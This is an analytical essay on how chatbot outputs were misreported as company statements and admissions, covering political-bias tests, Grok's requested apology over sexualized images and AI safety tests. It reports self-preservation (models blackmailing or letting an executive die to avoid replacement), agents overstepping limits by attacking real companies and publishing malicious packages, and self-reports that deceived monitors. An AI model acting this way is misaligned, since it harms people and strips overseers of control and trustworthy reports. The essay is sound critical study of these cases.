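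Some coverage treated the replies as if Anthropic had made them. The Gizmodo article said it was interesting to "get Claude on record" and suggested that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might one day have to answer for the replies before Congress. A committee could reasonably ask him whether they were accurate, or why his product changes its answers to suit the user, but it could not treat the replies as Anthropic's own testimony about its data practices.

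The video is weaker evidence of an effect on policy than either the executive order or the Missouri letters. It shows an elected official using a chatbot's answer to persuade the public, but Sanders had already proposed a moratorium on data centers. If anything, his position shaped Claude's answer. IBTimes UK (2026) reported the reversal, so its readers could at least see that Claude had first favored another approach.

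### Measuring a political leaning

Some campaigners used the "screenshot attack" that Willison describes and forbade any hedging. The Western Journal reports that Christopher Stanley, who works on security at X, asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT the Jenner question with the instruction "Single word yes/no". Gemini and ChatGPT both answered no. That instruction would have cut Gemini's original reply to The Rabbit Hole to its first word. Stanley also asked what the chatbot itself would do, whereas the earlier prompt had asked what was okay. A one-word answer doesn't show which of these questions the model's output reflects.

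MRC's next study also used forced choice, but with a better design. In July 2025, according to NewsBusters' *Woke AI Fights Back, Attacks Trump* (2025), MRC researchers asked seven chatbots to "Answer in one word" whether various leaders were good at their jobs, changing only the name and title. The identical wording makes the answers comparable, but equal answers are not necessarily neutral. The list included Abraham Lincoln and Andrew Johnson, and rating both the same would mean ignoring most of what historians have written about them.

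A test of political leaning therefore needs many pairs of prompts that differ only in the party or cause, on matters where equal treatment is a reasonable standard. Suppose a chatbot agrees to write a campaign speech in a share p_A of n runs for one party and p_B of n runs for the other. The measured gap is p_A − p_B, and its 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

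If the shares are 60% and 40%, the gap is 20 points. With 20 runs for each party, the margin of error is about 30 points, so the gap could easily be chance. With 200 runs each, the margin is about 10 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. A single run for each party gives no usable estimate. Even the larger test covers only one wording.

Chatbot answers also vary with the identity of the user. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III are studying how chatbots answer voters' questions. They told Tiffany Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy. They were still working out how to analyze the data rigorously, but Berinsky thought voters should be wary of treating AI as a neutral source.

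Other tests do show a political leaning. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* describes tests by Forum AI in which tonal bias was common even on politically neutral subjects. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT tended to present the facts with a leftward slant, and Grok with a rightward one. Accuracy was 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. The most and least accurate chatbots leaned in opposite directions, but Claude leaned left and was almost as inaccurate as Grok. Slanted tone and factual error are therefore poor guides to each other.

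When users ask whom to vote for, ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots tend to favor certain parties, according to *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds*. This forced choice can arise in ordinary use because it comes from voters rather than from campaigners looking for a quotation. The result therefore supports complaints about bias far better than an answer to a question about nuclear war does, though it doesn't show that anyone at the companies intended the preference.

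### Auditing answers that have a right answer

Chatbot answers about how to vote can be checked without defining neutrality, because election offices publish the correct answers. In January 2024, about 50 election officials, researchers, journalists and others tested five leading models on such questions. A majority of the raters judged about half the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. One model's answer was that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows. The raters considered only a small portion of the answers biased.

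The testers reached the models through developer interfaces, which let programmers build a model into their own software. The organizers acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web versions. The error rate is therefore a better measure of the underlying models than of the answers voters would have read on the chatbots' websites.

A voter who gives up on an unreliable chatbot benefits only if the source they use instead is more accurate, so chatbot error rates should also be compared with those of other sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time, and compared how often chatbots and search engines failed to challenge such claims at all. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich,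 told NPR that traditional search was never perfectly neutral either.

Anyone can find out how much the choice of interface matters by putting the same questions to the website and the developer interface on the same day and comparing both sets of answers with the election offices' rules. Bailey could not have used such a check to determine where Trump belonged in a ranking "in regards to antisemitism", because the question had no agreed right answer.

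## Apologies and admissions written by chatbots, 2025 and 2026

Usually only the company that runs a chatbot has the records needed to check what the chatbot says about its own conduct. In 2025 and 2026, reporters repeatedly printed chatbots' accounts of their own failures as apologies or admissions. The best-documented case concerns sexualized images that Grok posted on X, xAI's social network, around New Year 2026.

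### The thread behind the apology

Anyone on X could reply to a photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 28 December 2025 it posted a sexualized image of two young girls. According to The London Economic, a user then asked Grok to estimate the girls' ages, and it put them in their early to mid teens. The user next asked about the legal consequences, and Grok's reply of 30 December listed federal laws and penalties. The user asked for a "heartfelt apology note" only after that reply.

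The girls' ages and the legal problem had already come up in the exchange. The apology estimates that the girls were 12 to 16, mentions a possible breach of "US laws on CSAM" (child sexual abuse material), and promises that xAI "is reviewing to prevent future issues". Ball says the whole text contains no information. Some of it did match the earlier exchange, but only the promise would have been news, and xAI had announced no review.

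### Reuters and the outlets that followed it

Ball suggests that Reuters reporters took this apology for a fuller statement from the company, but an early version of their story doesn't contain the apology. *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026) quotes other replies that Grok posted on 1 and 2 January. One mentions "isolated cases" in which users received such images. Another begins "As noted, we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them".

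The Daily Beast quotes more of Grok's reply about isolated cases, including the words "like the example you referenced" after "minimal clothing". Those words show that Grok was answering someone who had pointed to an example. Reuters ended its quotation just before them, so the part it quoted read like a press release.

Reuters had also emailed xAI for comment and received "Legacy Media Lies", a message the company routinely sent to journalists. CTV News, which republished the story, asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written Grok's statement and got the same reply. CTV reported this exchange, which was more than most outlets did, but it kept the headline that began "Grok says".

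Ball says other newsrooms then adapted the Reuters story. That fits the coverage by CNBC and The Guardian, which both mentioned lapses in safeguards. It doesn't explain Newsweek's headline about an apology, because the early Reuters version didn't include one. Newsweek must have drawn on something else, most likely the public thread on X. The requested apology also appears in CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* and in The Hill's *Musk’s AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*. Gizmodo also quoted it, with a warning, while Tech Digest used the replies about lapses.

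| Outlet | Wording | Likely output behind it | Apparent speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and Sriram for Reuters | "Grok says safeguard lapses led to images" | Replies about lapses | Grok |
| CNBC | "Musk's Grok AI bot is fixing safeguard 'lapses'" | Replies about lapses | Grok |
| The Guardian | "xAI says it is working to improve systems" | Replies about lapses | xAI |
| Tech Digest | xAI "has acknowledged lapses in safeguards" | Replies about lapses | xAI |
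| Newsweek | "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes" | Requested apology | Grok |
| CBS News | Grok "has independently taken some responsibility" | Requested apology | Grok |
| The Hill | Grok "apologized", "after a user asked for an apology" | Requested apology | Grok |
| Gizmodo | "generated at the prompting of a user, not issued by xAI" | Requested apology | Nobody at xAI |

The most serious change is from "Grok says" to "xAI says", because it attributes to the company a statement it did not make. A careful reader of "Grok says" can still wonder who is speaking. Tech Digest made this change within two sentences, introducing a post by Grok and then reporting that "the company" was fixing the problem. In *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, Fatimah (2026) of the German broadcaster DW treated Grok's output as a real activity, writing that Grok "is searching for solutions".

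CBS News got the circumstances backwards. Grok had produced the apology because somebody asked for it. The error also reached someone outside journalism. In the CBS article, Stefan Turkheimer of RAINN, an organization that works against sexual violence, objected to "xAI saying that these cases" were isolated. The word "isolated" came from Grok's reply to a user, so Turkheimer was treating the chatbot's output as the company's position, though he may have been relying on what a reporter read to him.

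### How Reuters changed its story

Within about a day, Reuters rewrote the story as *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces scrutiny over sexualized images* (2026), which no longer treated Grok as a spokesman and called its posts "sometimes contradictory". As evidence, it cited the reply about lapses and another that dismissed the images as "just pixels". The two replies differed because users had asked for different things, but the story didn't mention that a user had asked for the dismissive one as a "defiant non-apology".

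The version published as Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (2026) left out Grok's statements. Its reporters reviewed the public requests sent to Grok during ten minutes at midday on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to have it edit pictures of people so that they appeared to be wearing bikinis. Grok fully complied in at least 21 cases, producing images such as women in translucent bikinis, and partly complied in seven more. The reporters could not determine the full scale of the surge, and ten minutes is a short sample. Even so, the count is far more informative about the product than Grok's own reference to "isolated cases", and it does not depend on anything Grok generated about itself.

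### What xAI had done

A reader of the CNBC or Guardian wording would reasonably have concluded that xAI had found a fault, acknowledged it and begun to repair it. In its own statement on 2 January, X said that the site takes action "against illegal content on X", according to Reuters' *Democratic US senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app*. X was committing to police what people post, and it admitted nothing about Grok.

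Grok was still producing the images four days later, when a Wired review cited by Techdirt found at least 90 pictures of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes. The company limited image generation and editing that same week. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that on 14 January it announced "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing. The announcement came twelve days after Grok's output had described a fix as urgent and under way. By then X had spent weeks "mostly ignoring and mocking critics", according to NPR reporter Huo.

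The outputs probably also misdescribed the cause. "Lapses" and "a failure in safeguards" suggest that a protection broke, but the Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* describes a decision by managers. It reports that xAI had loosened its own limits on sexual material and ignored internal warnings. Musk blamed "adversarial hacking". The Post's account draws on documents and on interviews with former employees, some of them anonymous.

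### What officials acted on

On 2 January, the day of the first Reuters story, French ministers reported the content to prosecutors and called it "manifestly illegal". India's IT ministry gave X three days to report what it had done about the images. Ten days later the British regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act into whether X had met its duty to protect people in the UK from illegal content (Ofcom, 2026). Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*, also describes how governments reacted to the surge in images.

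In each case, officials said they were acting because of what the product had done. They did not wait, as they might have if they had believed that xAI was already fixing the fault. Ofcom kept its investigation open even after X announced real restrictions, which Ofcom welcomed as a "development".

A footnote in *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (2026; NCII stands for nonconsensual intimate imagery), from Senator Schiff's office, cites the Reuters story by a web address that still contains the original headline's words "grok says safeguard lapses". Reuters never changed the address, so anyone who cited the corrected story had to reproduce the old wording. The footnote is evidence that the senators' staff used the news report, but not that they relied on Grok's output.

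Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America, cites the same address in a request for enforcement. He draws the opposite lesson from the one critics feared, arguing that the individuals behind the product "can and must be held accountable". In *Science Democrats Slam Musk for Grok's Creation of Illicit Images* (2026), House Science Committee Democrats similarly ask why Musk allowed Grok to make the images.

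Some accounts of the official response still described the chatbot as if it were responsible. Bloomberg reported in *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) that the French government "accused Grok" of generating illegal content, while Reuters wrote that French ministers had reported X to prosecutors. Prosecutors can charge a company or its managers but not a chatbot, so the Reuters wording makes it clearer who was in legal trouble.

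### When the company wrote the words

Journalists have also made the reverse mistake of attributing a company's statement to its chatbot. In July 2025, after Grok praised Adolf Hitler, NBC News ran the headline "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". According to Parker Molloy's *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, people at xAI had written that apology and posted it on social media, so it was a genuine company statement from people a reporter could question.

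Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) contains a milder version of the same slip. In May 2025, Grok brought up a conspiracy theory about South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". The article's headline and later sentences attribute this explanation to xAI, but its opening sentence attributes it to Grok.

The way xAI uses the Grok account makes both mistakes easier to make. On 8 July 2025 the account, which automatically answers users, also carried a notice beginning "We are aware of recent posts made by Grok". Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) attributed the notice to xAI, which seems right. Six months later a reply from the same account used "we" similarly: "we've identified lapses in safeguards". A reporter who remembered July had some reason to think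 the company was speaking again. The wording alone could not establish whether it was, but the January texts were replies to individual users, so every newsroom should have asked what CTV asked.

During the July episode, Grok also generated explanations of its own conduct. After calling itself "MechaHitler", the name of a video game character, it later described this as "pure satire". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* points instead to an instruction about politically incorrect claims, which xAI added to the system prompt that weekend and deleted on Tuesday. The timing supports NPR's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the update may have included other changes. There is no comparable evidence for Grok's explanation.

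### "Please self-report what went wrong"

Also in July 2025, The Wall Street Journal sent subscribers an alert about a 30-year-old man. ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that he could make things travel faster than light, and doctors had hospitalized him several times for manic episodes. The alert described "a stunning moment of self reflection" in which ChatGPT "admitted to fueling a man's delusions". Molloy reports that the man's mother had typed "please self-report what went wrong".

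In that prompt, the mother presupposed that something had gone wrong and asked the chatbot to explain it, so the output was almost certain to read like a confession. It could still have been accurate. If she typed her request into her son's conversation, the model had the earlier exchange in its input and could have summarized it correctly. Grok's statement that xAI would conduct a review had no such basis. But the Journal's reporter could read the son's conversation too. One of the chatbot's replies said that "Crazy people don't stop to ask" whether they are crazy, and quoting that reply shows what the product did without relying on its later account.

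The model could not have learned from the conversation why OpenAI had released it in that state. The Journal's article had better evidence on this point. OpenAI had acknowledged in April that its GPT-4o model was "overly flattering or agreeable" and withdrawn an update, and the man's harmful conversations took place in May. Miles Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI for six years, told the newspaper that companies were trading off work on such flattery "against shipping new models". Molloy complains that the Journal buried this evidence under the confession. The complaint is fair about the alert, which many subscribers would have read without opening the article, but the article itself shows that a newspaper can print a chatbot's confession and still investigate the company.

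### Denials are just as easy to obtain

Reporters who treat a chatbot's admissions as evidence should give its denials the same weight. On 2 January 2026, a day after the reply about isolated cases, Grok replied to another user, "I don't generate any images of children in bikinis or intimate scenarios". The Daily Beast printed both replies and wrote that the chatbot had "changed its tune". A simpler explanation is that Grok generated two replies to two users, and neither involved an investigation.

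In July 2025, Grok answered a question about Musk's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. After the reply spread, Grok apologized for the "slip" in a follow-up. The original post disappeared almost a day later, and Grok then told users that screenshots of it were fabricated. Kat Tenbarge, who wrote *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* for Spitfire News, had a screen recording that proved the post was real.

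Tenbarge suspected that the people behind Grok were trying to rewrite history. Somebody presumably did delete the post, but the denials can be explained without such a plan. If Grok could no longer find the post, and does not usually write as Musk, then "the screenshot is fake" is a plausible continuation. Tenbarge cautions that a language model can neither lie nor tell the truth, although her headline uses the word "lying".

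### Gemini's "Yes"

The publishers' complaint against Google uses a chatbot's confession in its legal argument. In the passage Ball reproduces, Gemini's reply begins with "Yes" and mentions "a vast corpus of text that includes the content of The Fifth Season". The "Yes" suggests that somebody had asked whether the material came from Gemini's training data. The passage does not include the question, and an answer to such a question may largely repeat what the question suggested.

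How much the "Yes" proves depends on how often Gemini would generate it if the novel had *not* been in the training data. Bayes' rule gives the relation:

odds after the output = odds before × P(output if true) / P(output if false)

Suppose researchers asked the same question about many books and got "Yes" for 90% of those known to be in the training data and for 80% of those known not to be. Starting from even odds, a "Yes" would raise the probability that a given book was included only to about 53%. If only 10% of the books not in the training data got a "Yes", the probability would rise to 90%. These percentages are invented, but anyone with suitable books, such as novels published after training ended, could run the test. The confession in the complaint has no such comparison to support it.

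Ball argues that Gemini knows no more about its own training data than about the books used to train Claude or Grok. Gemini probably doesn't remember its training, but the claim is too strong because a model's output can still be evidence of what it was trained on. A model that can complete a long passage word for word has information in its weights that another model may lack. Plot summaries are weaker evidence, since reviews and fan sites also contain them.

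Edelson, whose firm represents the publishers, replied that if Google wants to argue that Gemini's discussion of its outputs has no legal significance, "we look forward to that argument and the implications of it". He did not defend Gemini's reliability as a witness. His answer makes sense for a lawyer trying to draw out the other side's argument, but a reporter who quotes the confession has no opposing party.

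### What a model can know about itself

A model's weights may retain a passage or a habit from training, but not the occasion on which the model learned it. Reading a log is much simpler, because the text is in the input. The reason for an earlier output, however, lies in computations that the text doesn't record. A model without access to those computations can still generate the sort of reason that people usually give.

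*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes one such invented reason. Anthropic's researchers traced the activity inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. That description is common in the training data, but it did not match what the model had done.

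Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning doesn't always mention what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases, and that of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%.

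At these rates, a model's failure to mention a motive is almost no evidence that the motive was absent. If Claude is equally likely to have used a hint or not, and never mentions a hint it did not use, then the hint's absence from its reasoning lowers the probability that Claude used it only from 50% to about 43%.

Other experiments have found real but patchy self-knowledge. For *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which it chose risky options over safe ones. The examples never described this as a taste for risk. When the researchers asked the model about itself, its outputs described a bold, risk-seeking character. Training can therefore leave a model able to describe a habit it acquired, without any memory of the examples, but this is far from being able to name a particular novel.

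In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey altered a model's internal state and checked whether its self-reports changed to match. He recorded the pattern of activity associated with a concept, added it while the model was processing something unrelated, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of runs, and it hardly ever reported an injection when there had been none. A correct detection is therefore informative, but a failure to report anything is not, since the model usually failed to identify concepts that had been injected.

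Lindsey also produced what amounts to a false admission. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When he also planted the pattern for that word in the model's earlier internal activity, the model tended to accept the word as intended, sometimes with an invented explanation. The self-report depended on the model's internal state, but it was still false because Lindsey had inserted the word.

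How far any of this counts as introspection is still disputed, and the experiments used a handful of models under controlled conditions. None of the experiments involved asking a chatbot what its manufacturer was planning, and even perfect insight into its own activations would not have let Grok know whether xAI had started a review.

### Is a self-report worth nothing?

Techdirt's headline on the Grok coverage says that no language model "ever 'admits' to anything". Molloy goes further in her article on the Journal alert, writing that ChatGPT cannot acknowledge its behavior "because it doesn't have behavior. It has outputs." If an admission means accepting responsibility, the critics are right about all these cases, because nobody at xAI or OpenAI had approved the words. In the October 2026 essay *Confession Is Not a Bug Fix*, Brinsa adds that an incident review has to establish what failed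 and whether the correction works, which a convincing apology cannot do.

"Worth nothing" is too strong as a claim about evidence. The self-reports in Lindsey's detections and from the risk-seeking GPT-4o tracked something real, and researchers could tell because they had made the change themselves. Reporters usually can't do that, but they can look for text the model might have copied and then find someone who can confirm what the chatbot said.

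In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's outputs revealed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the instruction on X (Fortune, 2025). Grok's self-report was correct, probably because the instruction was in the model's input. Babuschkin said that an xAI employee who had previously worked at OpenAI had made the change without approval. His explanation suited the company and also needed checking, but it came from a named person who could be asked how one employee had been able to make the change.

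## Safety tests and agent incidents reported as threats, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as an email account or a command line, so some of the text it generates has effects outside the chat, which Grok's apology did not. If an agent emails somebody a threat, the threat is an action as well as a statement, and a reporter can rightly treat it as news about the product. In 2025 and 2026 reporters covered both threats that researchers had provoked in invented settings and agents' break-ins at real organizations during tests. Readers could not always tell from a headline which of the two had happened.

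### Blackmail in a fictional office

In May 2025 Anthropic published a test in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the setup to Congress in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025). The researchers gave the model emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some scenarios, the model threatened to reveal the affair.

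A month later Anthropic reported test results for 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives figures for five. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. The researchers wrote that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" and that real deployments usually offer other options. In a harsher version, the model could let the executive die by canceling an emergency alert. Most of the models did so when they faced both replacement and a conflict of goals. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived".

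Nolan's articles contain these caveats, but the headlines mostly don't. The headline of Nolan's *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (2025) omits that the engineer and the affair were invented, although the summary directly below it describes the test as fictional. FOX 29 reported the emergency-alert scenario under the headline *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*. VentureBeat quoted one of Claude's threats at length and called it "a chilling message". The threat reads like evidence from a criminal case because it includes a 5 p.m. deadline and names two people who would receive details of the affair, but those people did not exist.

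The figure of 96% is also easy to misread. It is the highest rate among the models, and it applies only to agents already in the position the researchers had built. Suppose agents run N sessions, a share q of them put the agent in such a position, and the agent then turns to blackmail in a share r. The expected number of attempts is

N × q × r

The test estimated how often the model attempts the behavior in one setup (r), but not how often sessions produce such a situation (q). If q were one in 10 million, a number chosen only for illustration, a billion sessions would produce 100 such situations and, with r at 96%, about 96 attempts. This example shows why the test was worth running even though an ordinary user would almost never encounter the behavior. Both q and r would probably be lower in practice if real agents have more options than the fictional one had.

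Journalists could take the human-like language directly from their sources. Anthropic's researchers wrote that the models had not stumbled into misbehavior but "calculated it as the optimal path", and Clark told Congress that Claude had acted "in an attempt to preserve itself". Even a newspaper that avoided mental verbs in its own sentences would have had to decide how to report these statements.

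### How legislators retold it

| Speaker | The conduct | The setting |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, written testimony, June 2025 | Claude "attempted to blackmail the executive" in some scenarios | A fictional company, an "extreme experimental situation" |
| Representative Neal Dunn, June 2025 | Claude tried to blackmail "the chief engineer" | An experiment, which he stressed; no mention of fiction |
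| Lord Goldsmith, 8 January 2026 | An Anthropic system tried to blackmail "its managing engineer" | "in an experiment" |
| Bishop of Hereford, 29 January 2026 | "super AI" made threats of blackmail to "their programmers" | "Early experimental examples" |
| Senator Bernie Sanders, 25 February 2026 | AI "can even blackmail" | None |

Dunn, a Florida Republican, raised the test at the hearing where Clark testified. According to the transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), he had read about it in one of Clark's newsletters, so the story reached him from the company and not through a journalist. He was unsure whether the model was ChatGPT or Claude, and he worried that his own computer might turn on him and use his banking data. Clark replied that he shouldn't worry, because American companies do such research and publish it, and then talked about the danger of Chinese models. In *Congress Asks Better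 Questions*, the blogger thezvi objects that publishing a finding doesn't explain why nobody needs to worry about it.

Clark's written testimony had gone further, claiming that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The blackmail test does not support that contrast, since the Chinese model among Nolan's five had a lower blackmail rate than Claude. Clark also argued that DeepSeek had published no policy committing it to test for dangerous behavior, but that argument did not depend on the blackmail test.

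In Britain, both citations came in debates in the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament. Goldsmith presented the blackmail test as "a glimpse of what losing control looks like" (Hansard, 2026, the official record). The researchers had written the emails and could stop the test at will, so nobody had lost control. The test suggested what a model might do if people did. Three weeks later, in a debate about superintelligence on 29 January, the bishop changed more of the story by describing "super AI", although Claude Opus 4 was a commercial product well short of superintelligence (Hansard, 2026). He concluded that an international moratorium was "the only safe way forward". In the same debate, Baroness Neville-Jones mentioned an AI program that had "escaped autonomously on to the internet", without saying which program, when, or how she knew.

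Sanders did not mention the test. His speech in the Congressional Record (2026) lists lying, cheating and blackmail as "weird stuff" that AI already does, shortly before he announces a bill to ban new data centers. His statement "It can even blackmail" is literally accurate, because the experiment showed that models can compose and send such a threat. But many listeners would have taken it to mean that models do so in ordinary use, and the experiment gives no basis for thinking that.

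Statements in a hearing or debate are only middle-grade evidence of an effect on policy, and all of these speakers had other reasons for their positions. Speakers in the January debates also drew on a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, and on forecasts by AI executives. The peers who opened both debates thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. Speakers also drew on fiction. Lord Fairfax recommended the film *Ex Machina*, and at the American hearing Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi played a film clip of what he called a "rogue AI army".

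### The lesson of the chimpanzees

Six months before the Lords debates, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a detailed critique of such experiments. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

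The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers and reporters were enthralled. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange. The earlier researchers had collected the most impressive moments without asking how often they would occur by chance.

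Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in research on scheming, and one of their examples is a test of GPT-4 that the press had made famous. A researcher suggested that the model use TaskRabbit, a website for hiring workers, and a researcher had to do the browsing because the model couldn't. Retellings left out this help, as with The Guardian's spliced essay, and said that the model had hired a worker and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle meant to keep out bots. The full prompts and transcript are not public.

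They object that the blackmail test's design pushed the model toward the result. They note an admission of this in the published supplementary material, since the story blocked other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They argue that a model playing a role convincingly is like an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't predict what he will do offstage. For tests in which a model ignores an order to shut down while it is finishing a task, they propose a control in which researchers give a model two equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavers just as often, a survival motive may not be needed to explain the shutdown result.

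The dessert test would be a good check on claims about motive, but it would do less to settle whether the behavior is dangerous. An agent that ignores a shutdown command because its instructions conflict has still ignored it, and companies do give agents conflicting instructions. The actor comparison has a similar limit, because an actor's gun is a prop, but an agent with a real email account sends real email whether or not it is "playing" a blackmailer.

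Summerfield and colleagues also think the risk may be real, which is why they want better experiments. Training can reward the wrong thing when developers specify a goal loosely. Models may copy the many examples of human scheming in their training text. Agents already take intermediate steps nobody asked for, such as downloading a software library to finish a coding job.

By summer 2026 Anthropic (2026) had run new simulations on 14 models from six developers, and it also cited a case from outside the laboratory. An autonomous agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, in Anthropic's words "to coerce him into reversing the decision". The article is direct evidence of the attack, but the purpose is an inference. Judging how far the agent acted on its own would also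 require the agent's logs and its operator's instructions.

### Break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. Anthropic then searched its own records, announced three incidents on 30 July, and later found a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from a case in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet.

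| Test | How the agent reached outside systems | Documented conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Broke out of an isolated environment | Compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Published a malicious software package and used credentials leaked by a system that installed it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records |
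| Anthropic research model | Misconfiguration | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK institute | Deliberate access | Reportedly used fake profiles to press a project to accept malicious code |

The four Anthropic incidents came from "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. The prompts wrongly told the models that they had no internet access and did not specify which systems they were allowed to attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number that it needed to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free disposable email service, opened an account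 on the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and uploaded three versions of its package. Fifteen systems installed the package.

Almost everything the public knows about these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how they look. But the company reviewed about 481 million transcripts for further cases, released the Mythos 5 transcript, and signed an agreement giving the independent evaluator METR access to its records and staff. Outsiders can check at least part of this account, which they could not do with Grok's statement that xAI had found "lapses in safeguards".

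### What Claude "believed"

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, meaning that the fault lay mainly in the test setup rather than in the model's dispositions. It argued that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. The evidence for this belief was Claude's written reasoning, in which it repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic therefore relied on a self-report to explain its own product's misconduct, although it knew the research on such reports.

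In a letter of 10 August, Rep. Casar's office (2026) asked Anthropic what made "a transcript-only inference strong enough to carry the classification". The office cited Anthropic's own finding that a model's written reasoning often omits what influenced its answer. It also asked whether the company had examined the model's internal activity or rerun the incidents with changed evidence.

Anthropic's September assessment reports such tests. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in its transcript, edited the evidence it saw, and observed whether its actions changed. Signs that the target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its conduct, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had attacked only because it thought the target was simulated, those signs should have stopped it. In another check, separate copies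 of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the incident without the preceding conversation, and they were much more likely to interpret the results as coming from a real system.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing the task and had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, which the company calls biased reasoning. It conceded that its July account had been too confident about the model's beliefs, because the only evidence for them was the model's own statements, and attributed this overconfidence to its wish to disclose quickly. Nobody has shown that the lawmakers' question prompted the new tests, but it was the right question, and reporters could usefully have asked it on 30 July.

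The other two models that Anthropic studied closely behaved differently. Opus 4.7's reasoning correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In the published transcript, the research model stopped as soon as its reasoning identified the target as real, but on most reruns it continued the attack.

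The written reasoning misled software as well as people. Monitoring programs that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that looked only at the model's actions would have had a malicious package as evidence.

### Did the agents go rogue?

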